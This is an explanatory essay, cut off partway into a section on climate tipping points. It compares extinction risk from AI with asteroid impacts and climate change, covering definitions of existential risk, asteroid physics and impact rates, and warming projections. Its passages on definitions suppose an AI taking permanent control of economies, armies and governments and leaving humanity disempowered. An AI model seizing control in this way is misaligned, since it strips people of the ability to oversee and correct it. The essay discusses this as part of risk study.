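# Is the extinction risk from AI comparable to asteroid impacts and climate change?

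## What makes a risk catastrophic and what makes it existential

Extinction risk is the chance that every human dies. Standard examples include asteroid impacts, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a more recent example. In 2023, many AI researchers signed a public statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Critics respond that an AI system is software running on computers in large buildings, and that such software poses no obvious threat to humanity.

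The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the US Department of Homeland Security to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risks. *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024), a commentary on that assessment, lists the six areas of risk that Congress had in mind: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. Being listed together doesn't make these risks alike, and whether AI belongs with the other five depends partly on facts about AI and partly on what "threat" means. If it means that everyone dies, an AI that took permanent control of the world but kept people alive would not qualify. That AI would qualify if "threat" means that humanity loses its future, but so might some outcomes that few people would call a catastrophe.

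### Scope and severity

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in *Existential Risks* (2002) sorted risks by how many people they threaten and how badly each person would fare. He used three sizes (personal, local, global) and two intensities (endurable, terminal), which give six categories. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. He called risks that are both global and terminal existential. From the start, "terminal" included outcomes that people survive, such as a lifetime prison sentence for one person or permanent enslavement for a whole people.

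Eleven years later, Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* divided scope and severity into more categories. Scope ranges from personal, local and global to trans-generational (many generations suffer) and pan-generational (all or almost all future generations do). Severity ranges from imperceptible to endurable to crushing, where crushing means death or a permanent and drastic drop in quality of life. An existential risk is both pan-generational and crushing.

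The asteroid that ended the dinosaurs 66 million years ago belongs in the extreme corner of the grid, assuming a repeat would leave no humans. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, call an impact on that scale perhaps the clearest example of an existential risk. They class a large pandemic as a global catastrophic risk, a wider category that covers serious harm on a world scale, including harm from which humanity could recover. A pandemic can reach every country and kill a great many people, but later generations carry on. A regional famine is crushing for those who starve but local in scope, so it belongs in the same box as genocide.

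There is no agreed minimum threshold for a "global catastrophic" risk. Grey and Segerie (2025), in the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, set it at roughly a tenth of the world's population affected. In a passage that Pielke quotes, the federal assessment cites a report that, for health risks from climate change, reserved the term for an event that kills a quarter of the population, about 2 billion people. The same hazard could therefore count as catastrophic under the first definition but not the second.

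Bostrom treats probability as a third dimension, separate from the two axes, so two hazards can fall in the same corner even if one is a million times more likely than the other.

### Broad and narrow definitions

Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In 2013 he added that the extinction must be premature and that the lost potential must be for *desirable* development. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord shortened the definition to risks that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Under each definition, extinction is the clearest case but not the only one. Bostrom lists three others: permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never comes close to the most advanced technology it could have had; flawed realisation, in which it gets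 there in a form that is irreparably bad; and later ruin after a good start. Ord sorts the outcomes by what becomes locked in, which may be a world without humans, one without civilisation, or one whose civilisation is intact but permanently terrible. When Andy Fitch asked him in an interview for examples with survivors, Ord described people forever reduced to foraging on a ruined planet, and a global totalitarian regime that never falls.

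The 2022 Act defines existential risk much more narrowly, as the potential for an outcome "that would result in human extinction" (U.S. Code, 2022). It defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could significantly harm or set back civilisation at the global scale.

The two definitions differ most over AI. Suppose AI systems come to run the world's economy, armies and governments, and people can't take back control, but several billion of them survive. This is usually called disempowerment, the permanent loss of humanity's ability to decide its own future. Grey and Segerie list it as an existential outcome alongside extinction, and it also fits Bostrom's and Ord's wording. Under the Act it is only a global catastrophe, because humanity has not gone extinct.

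| Outcome | Bostrom and Ord | The 2022 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Every human dies | Existential | Existential |
| AI takes permanent control and people live on | Existential | Global catastrophic |
| Civilisation collapses and never returns | Existential | Global catastrophic |
| A pandemic kills a tenth of humanity, which then recovers | Global catastrophic | Global catastrophic |
| People live well for a billion years without major technical progress | Existential for Bostrom | Neither |

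Scholars disagree about which usage of the term is most common. Vold and Harris found only one author who restricts it to extinction, yet they cite two other works that describe this narrow sense as the most common. A forecast of "existential catastrophe" from AI may include outcomes in which many people survive, so it isn't directly comparable to an estimate of the chance that an asteroid kills everyone.

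In the broad definition, Bostrom takes humanity to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, so descendants who had changed beyond our species would still count. Read literally, the definition might also include an AI that killed every human. Bostrom plainly doesn't intend that reading, since he lists a badly programmed superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) among the causes of extinction. But the broad definition still concerns the survival of something other than *Homo sapiens*, a complication that the Act's definition doesn't have.

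### Parfit's comparison, and an objection

The best-known argument for treating extinction as a separate class of risk comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in a 1984 passage that Bostrom quotes at length. Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is clearly worse than the one before, but people disagree about which difference is greater. Parfit expected most readers to choose the difference between peace and the 99 per cent war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

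Parfit's argument depends on counting the people who would have come later. If only the 8 billion people alive today counted, the common answer would be right by 99 to 1, because the 99 per cent war would kill 7.92 billion of them and killing the rest would add 80 million. But the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years. Bostrom calculates that if a billion people could live on it at any one time, at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length are possible (a billion people, times a billion years, divided by about a hundred years each). Survivors of the 99 per cent war may rebuild and have those descendants, while total war would prevent all of those lives, which is more than a million times the number of people the 99 per cent war would kill.

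The comparison holds only if the survivors recover. If the remaining 80 million people never rebuilt, the 99 per cent war would destroy most of the future that extinction would destroy, and it would also be an existential catastrophe on the broad definitions.

Parfit's conclusion also needs an ethical premise. Bostrom's is that lives usually have positive value, that this value adds up, and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. A reader could weight each future life at a hundred-thousandth of a present one and still side with Parfit; the order reverses only if the weight falls below about one part in 1.3 million. But some people think nothing is lost when a person never comes to exist. They give future lives zero weight, so for them the common answer stands. Beckstead's *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk* accordingly treats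 the importance of preventing extinction as depending heavily on whether it matters that people exist in the future.

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that the problem begins with the definition. Defining an existential catastrophe as a loss of future value requires a view of what is valuable, and they argue that the field's founding texts rely on total utilitarianism (maximise the sum of well-being), transhumanism (there is value in moving beyond present human biology) and strong longtermism (effects on the far future matter most when choosing what to do). They doubt that most people hold any of these positions, and cite a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family to which utilitarianism belongs. Their most telling example, in the last row of the table, is that a billion years of fair and sustainable life without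 great technical advance counts as an existential catastrophe, as does a nuclear war that kills everyone next year. They would separate the study of extinction and global catastrophe from the ethics of whether extinction is bad and which societies are good.

Bostrom partially answers this by saying that an existential catastrophe, as he defines it, need not be bad all things considered, so premature extinction counts whatever one's theory of value. This answer doesn't extend to stagnation or flawed realisation, where the definition depends entirely on the word "desirable". The objection therefore seems right about the billion-year plateau. It has much less force for a permanent world tyranny, or an AI that permanently strips people of control, because hardly any moral outlook would welcome either. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, makes a different complaint,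 that Bostrom's selective criteria have led the field to neglect a large body of work on genocide.

When comparing hazards, it is sensible to separate the question of whether a hazard could kill everyone from the question of whether it could leave survivors but destroy humanity's long-term potential. We can answer the first question without a theory of value.

### Routes to extinction, and timing

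A hazard can cause extinction directly or indirectly, a distinction Vold and Harris take from a 2020 paper by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues. A direct risk kills everyone itself. One of their examples is a gamma-ray burst, a blast of radiation from space, that strikes the entire planet. Direct extinction is difficult because the hazard has to reach everyone, including people on remote islands and in submarines. An indirect risk removes the conditions people need to survive. The explosions in a nuclear war would be unlikely to kill everyone, but they could make land uninhabitable and essential resources scarce, and people could die out over the following years. In 2021 Vold and Harris judged direct extinction by AI even less probable than indirect extinction.

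Proving that a hazard can't kill everyone at once doesn't rule it out as an extinction risk, because it might still cause extinction indirectly. But anyone who argues for an indirect route also has to show that the damage would last long enough and spread widely enough that no group anywhere survives.

A risk factor raises the chance of other catastrophes, or makes recovery harder, without being the final cause. Ord's main example is war between great powers. A factor is measured by how much total risk would fall if it could be ruled out, and Ord told Fitch that ruling out great-power war would remove perhaps a tenth of the existential risk of the coming century. He puts the contribution at more than one percentage point in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. These figures are his judgements and are not based on a data set. Ord also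 thinks that climate change matters more as a risk factor than as a direct cause, and he names mass unemployment caused by AI as another possible factor, so AI can be both a direct hazard and a risk factor.

Adding a list of hazards to a list of risk factors can count the same deaths twice. If climate change worsens a dispute that ends in nuclear war, for example, the deaths would appear under nuclear war in the list of hazards and under climate change in the list of risk factors.

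Risks also differ in their timing. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) follows Bostrom's 2014 book in distinguishing state risks from transition risks. A state risk builds up for as long as a condition lasts. Asteroids are an example, because each year that the Earth has no defence carries a small chance of a strike. A transition risk is concentrated around a particular change, such as the arrival of superintelligent AI.

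If a state risk has the same chance *p* of causing a catastrophe every year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With an illustrative *p* of one in a million, that comes to about 0.01 per cent over a century and 63 per cent over a million years. The forum post *What is existential security* points out that even a very low yearly risk, if it never falls, practically guarantees a catastrophe given enough time. A transition risk has no comparable yearly rate, so dividing a century's AI risk by a hundred gives a number that may not match the risk in any actual year.

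Every year without an asteroid defence adds a little risk, whereas delaying a dangerous technology by a year may lower the risk if people use that year to make it safer. McAleese points out that all the state risks keep accumulating during the delay. He assumes that, soon after a superintelligent system appears, it will either cause a catastrophe or be safe and powerful enough to prevent all later ones. If imperfectly controlled systems instead stayed in use for decades, AI would be more like a state risk.

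### Five respects of comparison

Two hazards can be compared in five respects: how probable they are, how bad the worst outcome is, how clear the mechanism is, how good the evidence is, and what means exist to prevent them. The 2022 Act, as published on govinfo, calls for a report that covers several of these: the factors that affect each risk's likelihood and potential consequences, and whatever limits the government's ability to assess the risk.

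An estimate of a risk's probability needs a period, a definition of the outcome, and an explanation of what kind of probability is meant. For most of these hazards nobody can count past cases, and Bostrom uses "probability" to mean the confidence that an ideally reasonable observer would have on the evidence currently available. In this sense the first atomic bomb test carried an existential risk. Some people at the time feared that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but they had to act on what they knew then.

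The worst outcome is the furthest point a hazard could reach on the grid, however unlikely. Clarity of mechanism is whether anyone can describe every step from the cause to the last death. Neither determines the probability, because a fully understood mechanism can almost never operate and a vague one can turn out to be real.

The evidence about these risks ranges from measurement to theoretical argument. Impact records and scientific models provide evidence about asteroids. Bostrom adds that humanity has survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, so one of them is unlikely to cause extinction in the next hundred. That record doesn't provide similar reassurance about technologies that didn't exist for most of it. Vold and Harris go further, arguing that because an existential catastrophe would be unprecedented, any argument that something could cause one has to be theoretical.

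A risk can be large even when the evidence for it is weak, and weak evidence can even raise a very low estimate. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake, in which case the real chance is one in a thousand. The possibility of a mistake alone then contributes one in a million, a thousand times the original figure. These invented numbers illustrate Bostrom's reasoning, which applies most strongly to new technology and poorly understood natural processes.

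Societies have mostly learned to manage dangers by suffering them and repairing the damage afterwards. Bostrom and Ord both stress that nobody could do this after an existential catastrophe. People therefore have to act beforehand, either to stop the hazard, as they might with an asteroid, or to build up reserves so that more people survive it.

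## Asteroid impacts

Asteroids are rocky or metallic bodies that orbit the Sun, mostly between Mars and Jupiter. Comets are icy, and most spend nearly all their time far beyond the planets. Some of both cross the Earth's path, and the geological record shows that large ones have hit it. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), which the US research organisation RAND produced to meet the 2022 Act, ranks a large impact above every other threat from space to human existence.

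### How a large impact kills

The damage from an impact depends mainly on its energy, which is half the asteroid's mass times the square of its speed. A spherical asteroid 10 kilometres across with a density of 3,000 kilograms per cubic metre has a mass of about 1.6 × 10<sup>15</sup> kilograms. At 20 kilometres per second, it would hit with about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> joules, or roughly 75 million megatons of TNT. This is close to the 100 million megatons that *How a Near-Earth Object Impact Might Affect Society* gives for bodies more than 10 kilometres across.

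For asteroids of the same speed and density, impact energy grows with the cube of the diameter. Willis and colleagues estimate that a 50-metre object would have an impact energy of about 10 megatons, comparable to a very large nuclear weapon. A 10-kilometre asteroid is 200 times as wide, so it would have 8 million times as much energy.

The first deaths come from blast and heat. In 2013 a rock only about 18 metres across broke up some 30 kilometres above the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, and the blast wave shattered windows and injured more than 1,000 people. A large asteroid reaches the ground mostly intact, where it digs a crater, throws out hot rock, and can set off earthquakes and tsunamis. These effects can kill people thousands of kilometres away, but many people on the far side of the planet would probably survive the first day.

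The best-studied case of an asteroid impact darkening the Earth is Chicxulub, where an asteroid about 10 kilometres across struck what is now Mexico 66 million years ago. According to *The Chicxulub impact and its environmental consequences* (2022), the impact threw out several thousand gigatonnes of material at more than 5 kilometres per second, and the resulting cloud carried dust, soot and sulphate particles around the Earth within hours. Together with soot from wildfires, this material blocked sunlight and cooled the whole planet.

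Researchers who modelled the dust, sulphur and soot found that fine dust could have stayed in the air for up to 15 years, contributed to cooling of as much as 15°C and blocked photosynthesis for over 600 days, according to the science news service Scimex. If this happened again, farmers everywhere would lose at least one growing season to 600 days of darkness, and many would lose two. The cold could ruin crops even after the light returned, and livestock would starve as well. The world's grain stocks normally cover only some months of consumption, so most of the deaths would come from hunger. A large impact is therefore mainly an indirect extinction risk.

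Scientists disagree about which particles did the most harm. Many long blamed sulphate in the stratosphere, but *The Impact of Extinction* (2022) notes that nobody was sure how much of the sulphur reached it. A modelling study, *Causes and Climatic Consequences of the Impact Winter at the Cretaceous-Paleogene Boundary*, found that soot, sulphur and dust could each drastically reduce temperature and rainfall, and it singled out soot. The geophysicist Joanna Morgan, who was not involved in the study, told Smithsonian Magazine that this was "quite a bold statement". For example, soot and dust might clump together and fall out of the air sooner than the model assumed.

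Dust, soot and sulfate aerosols from a large impact would all make the world cold and dry, so which of them blocks the most sunlight hardly matters for the first harvest. It matters more for how long the winter lasts. *The Chicxulub impact and its environmental consequences* gives an uncertain range for that impact's winter, from many months to more than a decade. A community with two years of food could outlast a winter of many months but not one of a decade.

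### Whether a repeat would kill everyone

About 75 per cent of species died out after the Chicxulub impact. Willis and colleagues write that an impact of that size would lead to human extinction unless people prepared well ahead. Salotti (2022) argues in *Humanity extinction by asteroid impact* that a 10-kilometre asteroid could threaten large populations but would leave some places where people could survive. He associates human extinction with asteroids about 100 kilometres across.

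Neither work argues at length for its claim about a 10-kilometre impact. RAND bases its claim on the extinction of the dinosaurs, and elsewhere in the same chapter it says more weakly that an impact of more than a kilometre "could" lead to the extinction of many species, including humans. Salotti cites earlier studies in one sentence and spends the rest of his paper on much larger bodies.

The pattern of survival 66 million years ago gives some support to Salotti. The Royal Observatory of Belgium's *Dust played a major role in dinosaur demise* reports that species did better if they could lie dormant, as seeds or in burrows, or if they didn't depend on one kind of food. Humans can't hibernate, but they eat almost anything, and storing food serves a similar purpose to dormancy. The size of the human population also makes it more likely that some people would survive. If the impact and the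 famine killed all but one person in 100,000, about 80,000 would still be alive. To cause extinction, the winter would have to outlast all stored and improvised food everywhere, or leave groups too small and scattered to recover. That could happen, particularly if the cold lasted a decade, but on this evidence some people would more likely than not survive.

A 100-kilometre body would carry about 4.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> joules, some 1,500 times the energy worked out above, using Salotti's assumptions of a density of 2,000 kilograms per cubic metre and a speed of 30 kilometres per second. Hot rock vapour would envelop the planet, part of the ocean would boil away, and temperatures would rise by up to several hundred degrees before a winter that could last for centuries. Only people in sealed shelters would have a chance of surviving, and Salotti thinks these shelters might need several thousand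 occupants, along with their own energy, food and industry. Even then, he considers extinction highly probable but not certain.

Salotti chose 100 kilometres because the impact of an object that size would leave no natural refuge, making extinction nearly certain. Smaller objects might still cause extinction through famine. At some unknown size between 10 and 100 kilometres, the likely outcome changes from a few survivors to none.

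### How often impacts happen

Willis and colleagues give three return periods for asteroid impacts. A return period is the average time between events of a given size, so dividing a century by it gives the approximate chance of such an event per century.

| Diameter | Area of devastation | Return period | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 30 m | A city | About 100 years | One expected on average |
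| About 300 m | A country | About 100,000 years | About 1 in 1,000 |
| About 3 km | The whole world | About 10 million years | About 1 in 100,000 |

These figures are rough. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) cites an estimate of one impact by a body at least 5 kilometres across every 6 million years. That is more frequent than RAND's figure for 3-kilometre bodies, although larger impacts ought to be rarer. The paper also cites an estimate that an impact raises enough dust and sulphur compounds to seriously disrupt photosynthesis about once every 15 million years. These rates are about 1 in 60,000 and 1 in 150,000 per century, so 1 in 100,000 is a fair round number for an impact with severe worldwide effects.

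Ord's estimate for the next hundred years is ten times lower, at about a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet. This includes unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction, so his figure for extinction alone can't be higher. His estimate is lower because not every impact with worldwide effects would wipe out humanity, and because the return periods are long-run averages that don't reflect what astronomers know about the asteroids now in orbit.

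### From average rates to particular objects

Before astronomers surveyed the sky for asteroids, the best estimate of the next century's impact risk was the average rate over millions of years. Survey telescopes now photograph the sky repeatedly to find points of light that move against the stars. Astronomers calculate an object's orbit from several of its positions and project it forward. Once they know an asteroid's orbit well, they can usually rule out a collision for a century or more and exclude it from the risk estimate, so the remaining risk comes from asteroids that nobody has found.

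Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite one estimate that asteroids at least a kilometre across hit Earth about once in 500,000 years, a chance of 1 in 5,000 per century. Ord reports that surveys have traced the paths of about 95 per cent of them. If the other 5 per cent are as likely to hit as those were, the remaining chance is 1 in 100,000 per century, close to Ord's own figure of 1 in 120,000. Most of these impacts would involve asteroids not much wider than a kilometre, and some researchers think an impact of that size would not cause a global catastrophe. Leaving comets aside, a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of an impact that ends humanity's prospects implies that about one in eight of the impacts in Ord's figure would do so.

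Surveys are most complete for the largest asteroids, which pose the greatest extinction risk, because large asteroids are bright. Salotti lists four near-Earth asteroids more than 10 kilometres across, the largest 35 kilometres, while a formula fitted to the whole population predicts five. Surveys are much less complete for smaller asteroids. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 per cent of near-Earth objects above 140 metres by 2020, yet in 2024 Willis and colleagues described a substantial number of medium-sized asteroids as undiscovered. The known total keeps growing, and NASA was tracking more than 40,000 near-Earth asteroids by December 2025, according to Discover Magazine's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won't Strike the Moon in 2032* (2026).

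Willis and colleagues put the likelihood of a comet impact at less than 1 per cent of that of an asteroid impact, but comets tend to be larger and faster, and astronomers may spot one only months or a few years before it arrives. Salotti calculates a chance of about 2 in a trillion that a giant comet of about 100 kilometres will hit Earth in the next hundred years, with at most six years' warning. The chance would still be tiny if his estimate were off by the one or two orders of magnitude he allows for. According to *Hazards from Comets and Asteroids*, extrapolating from some 30 years of observation suggests that prompt human extinction is unlikely, but only if those years gave a complete picture. The role of rare, large comets that break up remains uncertain, and debris from one of them might be enough to bring down civilisation.

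### Asteroid 2024 YR4

An asteroid's estimated impact probability can change quickly. A NASA-funded telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. The asteroid was about 60 metres wide, big enough to devastate a city but far too small to threaten humanity. On 27 January 2025 the chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032 passed 1 per cent. Two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network sent the United Nations space office its first formal warning, under a procedure that had gone unused for more than a decade, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026).

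NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) reports that the asteroid's impact probability kept rising, to 2.3 per cent and then, on 18 February, to 3.1 per cent, the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. New data lowered it to 1.5 per cent the next day, to 0.28 per cent the day after, and to 0.004 per cent before the end of the month.

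The calculated chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth can rise without any change in the asteroid's path, and such a rise is normal even for an asteroid that is going to miss. Early observations fix an orbit only loosely, so astronomers calculate a long strip of places where the asteroid might be on the date in question. Suppose the strip is a million kilometres long, every point on it is equally likely, and the Earth, which is about 12,700 kilometres wide, lies somewhere on it. The chance of a hit is then about 1.3 per cent. If better data shorten the strip to 400,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3.2 per cent. With a little more data, the strip usually shrinks away from the Earth and the chance falls to almost nothing.

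For a while the asteroid 2024 YR4 could still have hit the Moon, with a probability that reached 4.3 per cent. By then it was too faint for any telescope except the James Webb Space Telescope, which observed it on 18 and 26 February 2026. NASA (2026) used those observations to rule out a lunar impact. It expects the asteroid to pass 21,200 kilometres from the Moon's surface and sees no significant risk to the Earth for the next century.

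The 3.1 per cent figure was a probability in Bostrom's sense, but it was calculated from a measured orbit using well-tested physics. Everyone could see which observations would resolve the uncertainty, and those observations resolved it within weeks.

### Deflection

If astronomers find an asteroid on a collision course early enough, a small push is enough to make it miss. Changing its speed by 2 centimetres per second would shift it by about 6,300 kilometres after ten years, roughly the Earth's radius. The actual shift depends on the orbit, but the calculation shows why warning time matters so much.

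NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) tested asteroid deflection in 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one called Didymos. The collision changed the time Dimorphos takes to complete an orbit by 32 minutes, according to FOX Weather's *Dangerous asteroid no longer expected to hit the moon in 2032*. An orbit had taken nearly 12 hours, so the change was about 4 or 5 per cent.

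The DART mission is good evidence that people can move an asteroid about 160 metres across by crashing a spacecraft into it. A 10-kilometre asteroid has roughly 250,000 times the volume, so the test doesn't show that the same method would work on a body large enough to threaten extinction. According to Willis and colleagues, no one had tested any other method of deflection by 2024. They consider nuclear explosives, set off a few hundred metres from the surface, the most effective option for most cases, but note that using them would raise considerable legal and diplomatic problems. Any mission would also take up to several years to design, build and fly. So far, the main protection against asteroids large enough to threaten extinction is knowing where they are.

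### What humanity's survival shows

Asteroids are only one natural hazard, and there may be others that nobody has thought of. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore set an upper limit on the extinction risk from all natural hazards combined. They quantify the argument from past survival, which Bostrom also makes, starting from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years.

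If the extinction rate is a constant *μ* per year, the chance of surviving *t* years is *e*<sup>−*μt*</sup>. Humanity's 200,000 years of survival would have had a one-in-ten chance if *μ* were ln(10) ÷ 200,000, which is about 1.2 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, or 1 in 87,000 per year. It would have had a one-in-a-million chance if *μ* were about 6.9 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, or roughly 1 in 14,000 per year. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the true rate is probably below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. If the record starts with the genus *Homo*, about 2 million years ago, the first limit falls to 1 in 870,000 per year.

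Over a century, those limits come to about 1 in 870, 1 in 140 and 1 in 8,700. They are upper bounds rather than estimates of the risk, and Ord's figure of 1 in 1,000,000 for asteroids and comets is far below all of them.

A long record of survival might reflect luck that every observer must have had, since a species that died out early has no scientists to date its fossils. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues address this by modelling how long a species takes to develop science. If this can happen by chance at any time, then when the extinction rate is high, the few species that develop science will mostly have done so early. With a typical survival time of 1,000 years, for example, observers would expect to look back on a record of about 1,000 years, even if science would normally take a million years to appear. A record of 200,000 years is therefore still evidence against high extinction rates.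 In this model, correcting for the observers' luck raises the limits on the extinction rate by less than a factor of two.

The answer fails if science can't appear before some fixed time has passed. If that time were close to 200,000 years, all observers would see a survival record at least that long, whatever the extinction rate, so they couldn't use the record to estimate the rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. They point to art and advanced tools in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before similar behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This gap suggests that the timing wasn't fixed.

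That is a judgement about prehistory rather than a proof, so the argument depends heavily on their checks against other data. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. The highest median rate they cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, well below the upper limits inferred from humanity's 200,000 years of survival. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. Human scientists could have appeared whether or not these other species survived, so this evidence is less open to the objection.

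The limits hold only for hazards that have stayed constant or declined over human history. Modern conditions can make a natural hazard worse, for instance if a government mistook a small impact for a nuclear attack and retaliated. The argument doesn't cover hazards that people have created, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues name nuclear weapons, human-caused climate change, biotechnology and artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking). The same formula also excludes little when the record is short. Humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years, and ln(10) ÷ 81 is about 0.028, so the one-in-ten test excludes only extinction rates above about 1 in 35 per year. The test excludes almost nothing for a technology only a few years old.

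## Climate change

Humanity's long survival is weak evidence that it will survive climate change, because people are causing the change and no earlier generation has lived through it. Burning coal, oil and gas adds carbon dioxide (CO<sub>2</sub>) to the air, where it absorbs heat that would otherwise escape to space. The Earth then warms until it again gives off as much energy as it takes in from the Sun. The Earth is already about 1.4°C warmer than before industrialisation, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026).

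People are already dying from the effects of climate change. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) lists more than 50,000 deaths in Europe in the summer of 2026 among recent climate impacts. On low-lying islands, higher seas turn fresh water salty and carry floods further inland. Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares* quotes a UN report's finding that on these islands "the collapse of habitability has already begun". The islanders may never get their homes back. Whether humanity as a whole could suffer a similar loss depends first on how hot the planet gets.

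### How much warming to expect

Every year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares countries' emissions with their climate targets. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports the main results of the latest comparison, from October 2026. UNEP projects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, 2.6°C if countries fully carry out their climate pledges, and about 2.1°C if they also meet their net-zero targets. In November, Climate Action Tracker projected 2.7°C under current policies and the same warming as UNEP in the other two cases.

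A rough calculation gives a similar result. UNEP estimates that every five years of CO<sub>2</sub> emissions at today's level adds about 0.1°C to peak warming. About 15 such periods remain before 2100, so constant emissions would add 1.5°C to the 1.4°C of warming so far, for a total of 2.9°C.

UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) also projected warming of 2.8°C under current policies, down from 3.1°C a year earlier. Projected warming under countries' pledges has since risen from 2.3–2.5°C to 2.6°C. A co-author of the 2026 report told reporters that this was because the United States had left the Paris Agreement and researchers had revised past emissions upwards. Emissions growth has slowed from an average of 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 per cent since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Emissions in 2025 were about the same as in 2024, and the figures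 are too uncertain to show whether they are now rising or falling.

These are central estimates, but extinction would depend on the extremes. The RAND assessment by Willis and colleagues takes the following probabilities from an earlier UNEP report. The probabilities assume that countries continue their policies and keep their commitments under the Paris Agreement.

| Warming in the 21st century | Probability |
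|---|---|
| Below 1.5°C | 0% |
| 1.5–2.0°C | 7% |
| 2.0–2.5°C | 37% |
| 2.5–3.0°C | 36% |
| 3.0–4.0°C | 19% |
| Above 4.0°C | 1% |

Elsewhere Willis and colleagues put the chance of more than 4°C of warming at less than 1 per cent. Their central estimate is just under 2.6°C, in line with UNEP's latest projection for pledges but below its 2.8°C projection for current policies. So if governments fail to keep their pledges, the chance of passing 4°C is probably somewhat higher than 1 per cent.

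Warming could also exceed 4°C if the climate reacts more strongly to CO<sub>2</sub> than scientists expect. Climate sensitivity is the warming that eventually follows a doubling of CO<sub>2</sub>. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, has a best estimate of 3°C. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) gives the IPCC's likely range as 2.5 to 4°C. Willis and colleagues note that values above 5°C remain possible. A sensitivity of 5°C would eventually produce two-thirds more warming than one of 3°C from the same amount of CO<sub>2</sub>, but part of that warming would come after 2100 because the oceans warm slowly.

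The 1 per cent figure covers only this century. UNEP expects temperatures to keep rising after 2100 under current policies, so a low chance of 4°C by 2100 doesn't imply a low chance of ever reaching it.

### Heat, humidity and hunger

Heat alone can kill people. Sweat cools the body only when it evaporates, and it evaporates slowly in humid air. Scientists measure the combined effect of heat and humidity with the wet-bulb temperature, the lowest temperature to which evaporation can cool a surface. The usual theoretical limit for survival is a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C, close to skin temperature. At that point even a healthy person resting in the shade with plenty of water overheats and dies within hours. Willis and colleagues cite a study by Vecellio and colleagues that measured people's tolerance and found a lower limit.

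This kind of heat could make some crowded regions deadly for part of the year, but it wouldn't reach everyone. Hot, humid lowlands would cross the limit first. Air cools by about 6°C per kilometre of altitude, so highlands would remain survivable long after nearby plains became dangerous. Most land at high latitudes would also remain survivable. Air conditioning protects people too, as long as they can afford it and the power stays on. A blackout during a severe heatwave could kill a great many people in one city or country, but billions elsewhere would be in no danger from the heat.

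Crop failure could affect more people, because countries trade food and a bad harvest in one place raises prices in others. Willis and colleagues report estimates of the yearly chance that several of the world's main grain regions will fail together in today's climate. These range from 0.25 to 50 per cent, depending on the crop and the regions. At 50 per cent, such a failure would happen every other year on average, so some of the modelled failures must be ones the world already copes with.

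Failures several years in a row would be much more dangerous, since they would use up the world's grain stocks. If each year had an independent 10 per cent chance of failure, the chance of failures in three particular years in a row would be 1 in 1,000. A lasting change in climate could make consecutive failures more likely than that.

Hunger could cause extinction only if it reached every group of people that can grow, catch or store food. Warming doesn't block sunlight, as the dust and soot from a large asteroid impact would. It shifts the areas where crops grow well, and would lengthen the growing season in parts of Canada and Russia while damaging harvests closer to the equator. Farmers can also switch crops, and plant breeders can make crops more tolerant of drought. Willis and colleagues warn that adaptation has limits, particularly in poor countries. Those limits could lead to famine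 on a terrible scale, but famine could kill everyone only if farming failed in cold regions as well as hot ones.

### Tipping points

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a change sustains itself. As an ice sheet melts, for example, its surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster. Past a certain point, the loss continues even if the climate stops warming.

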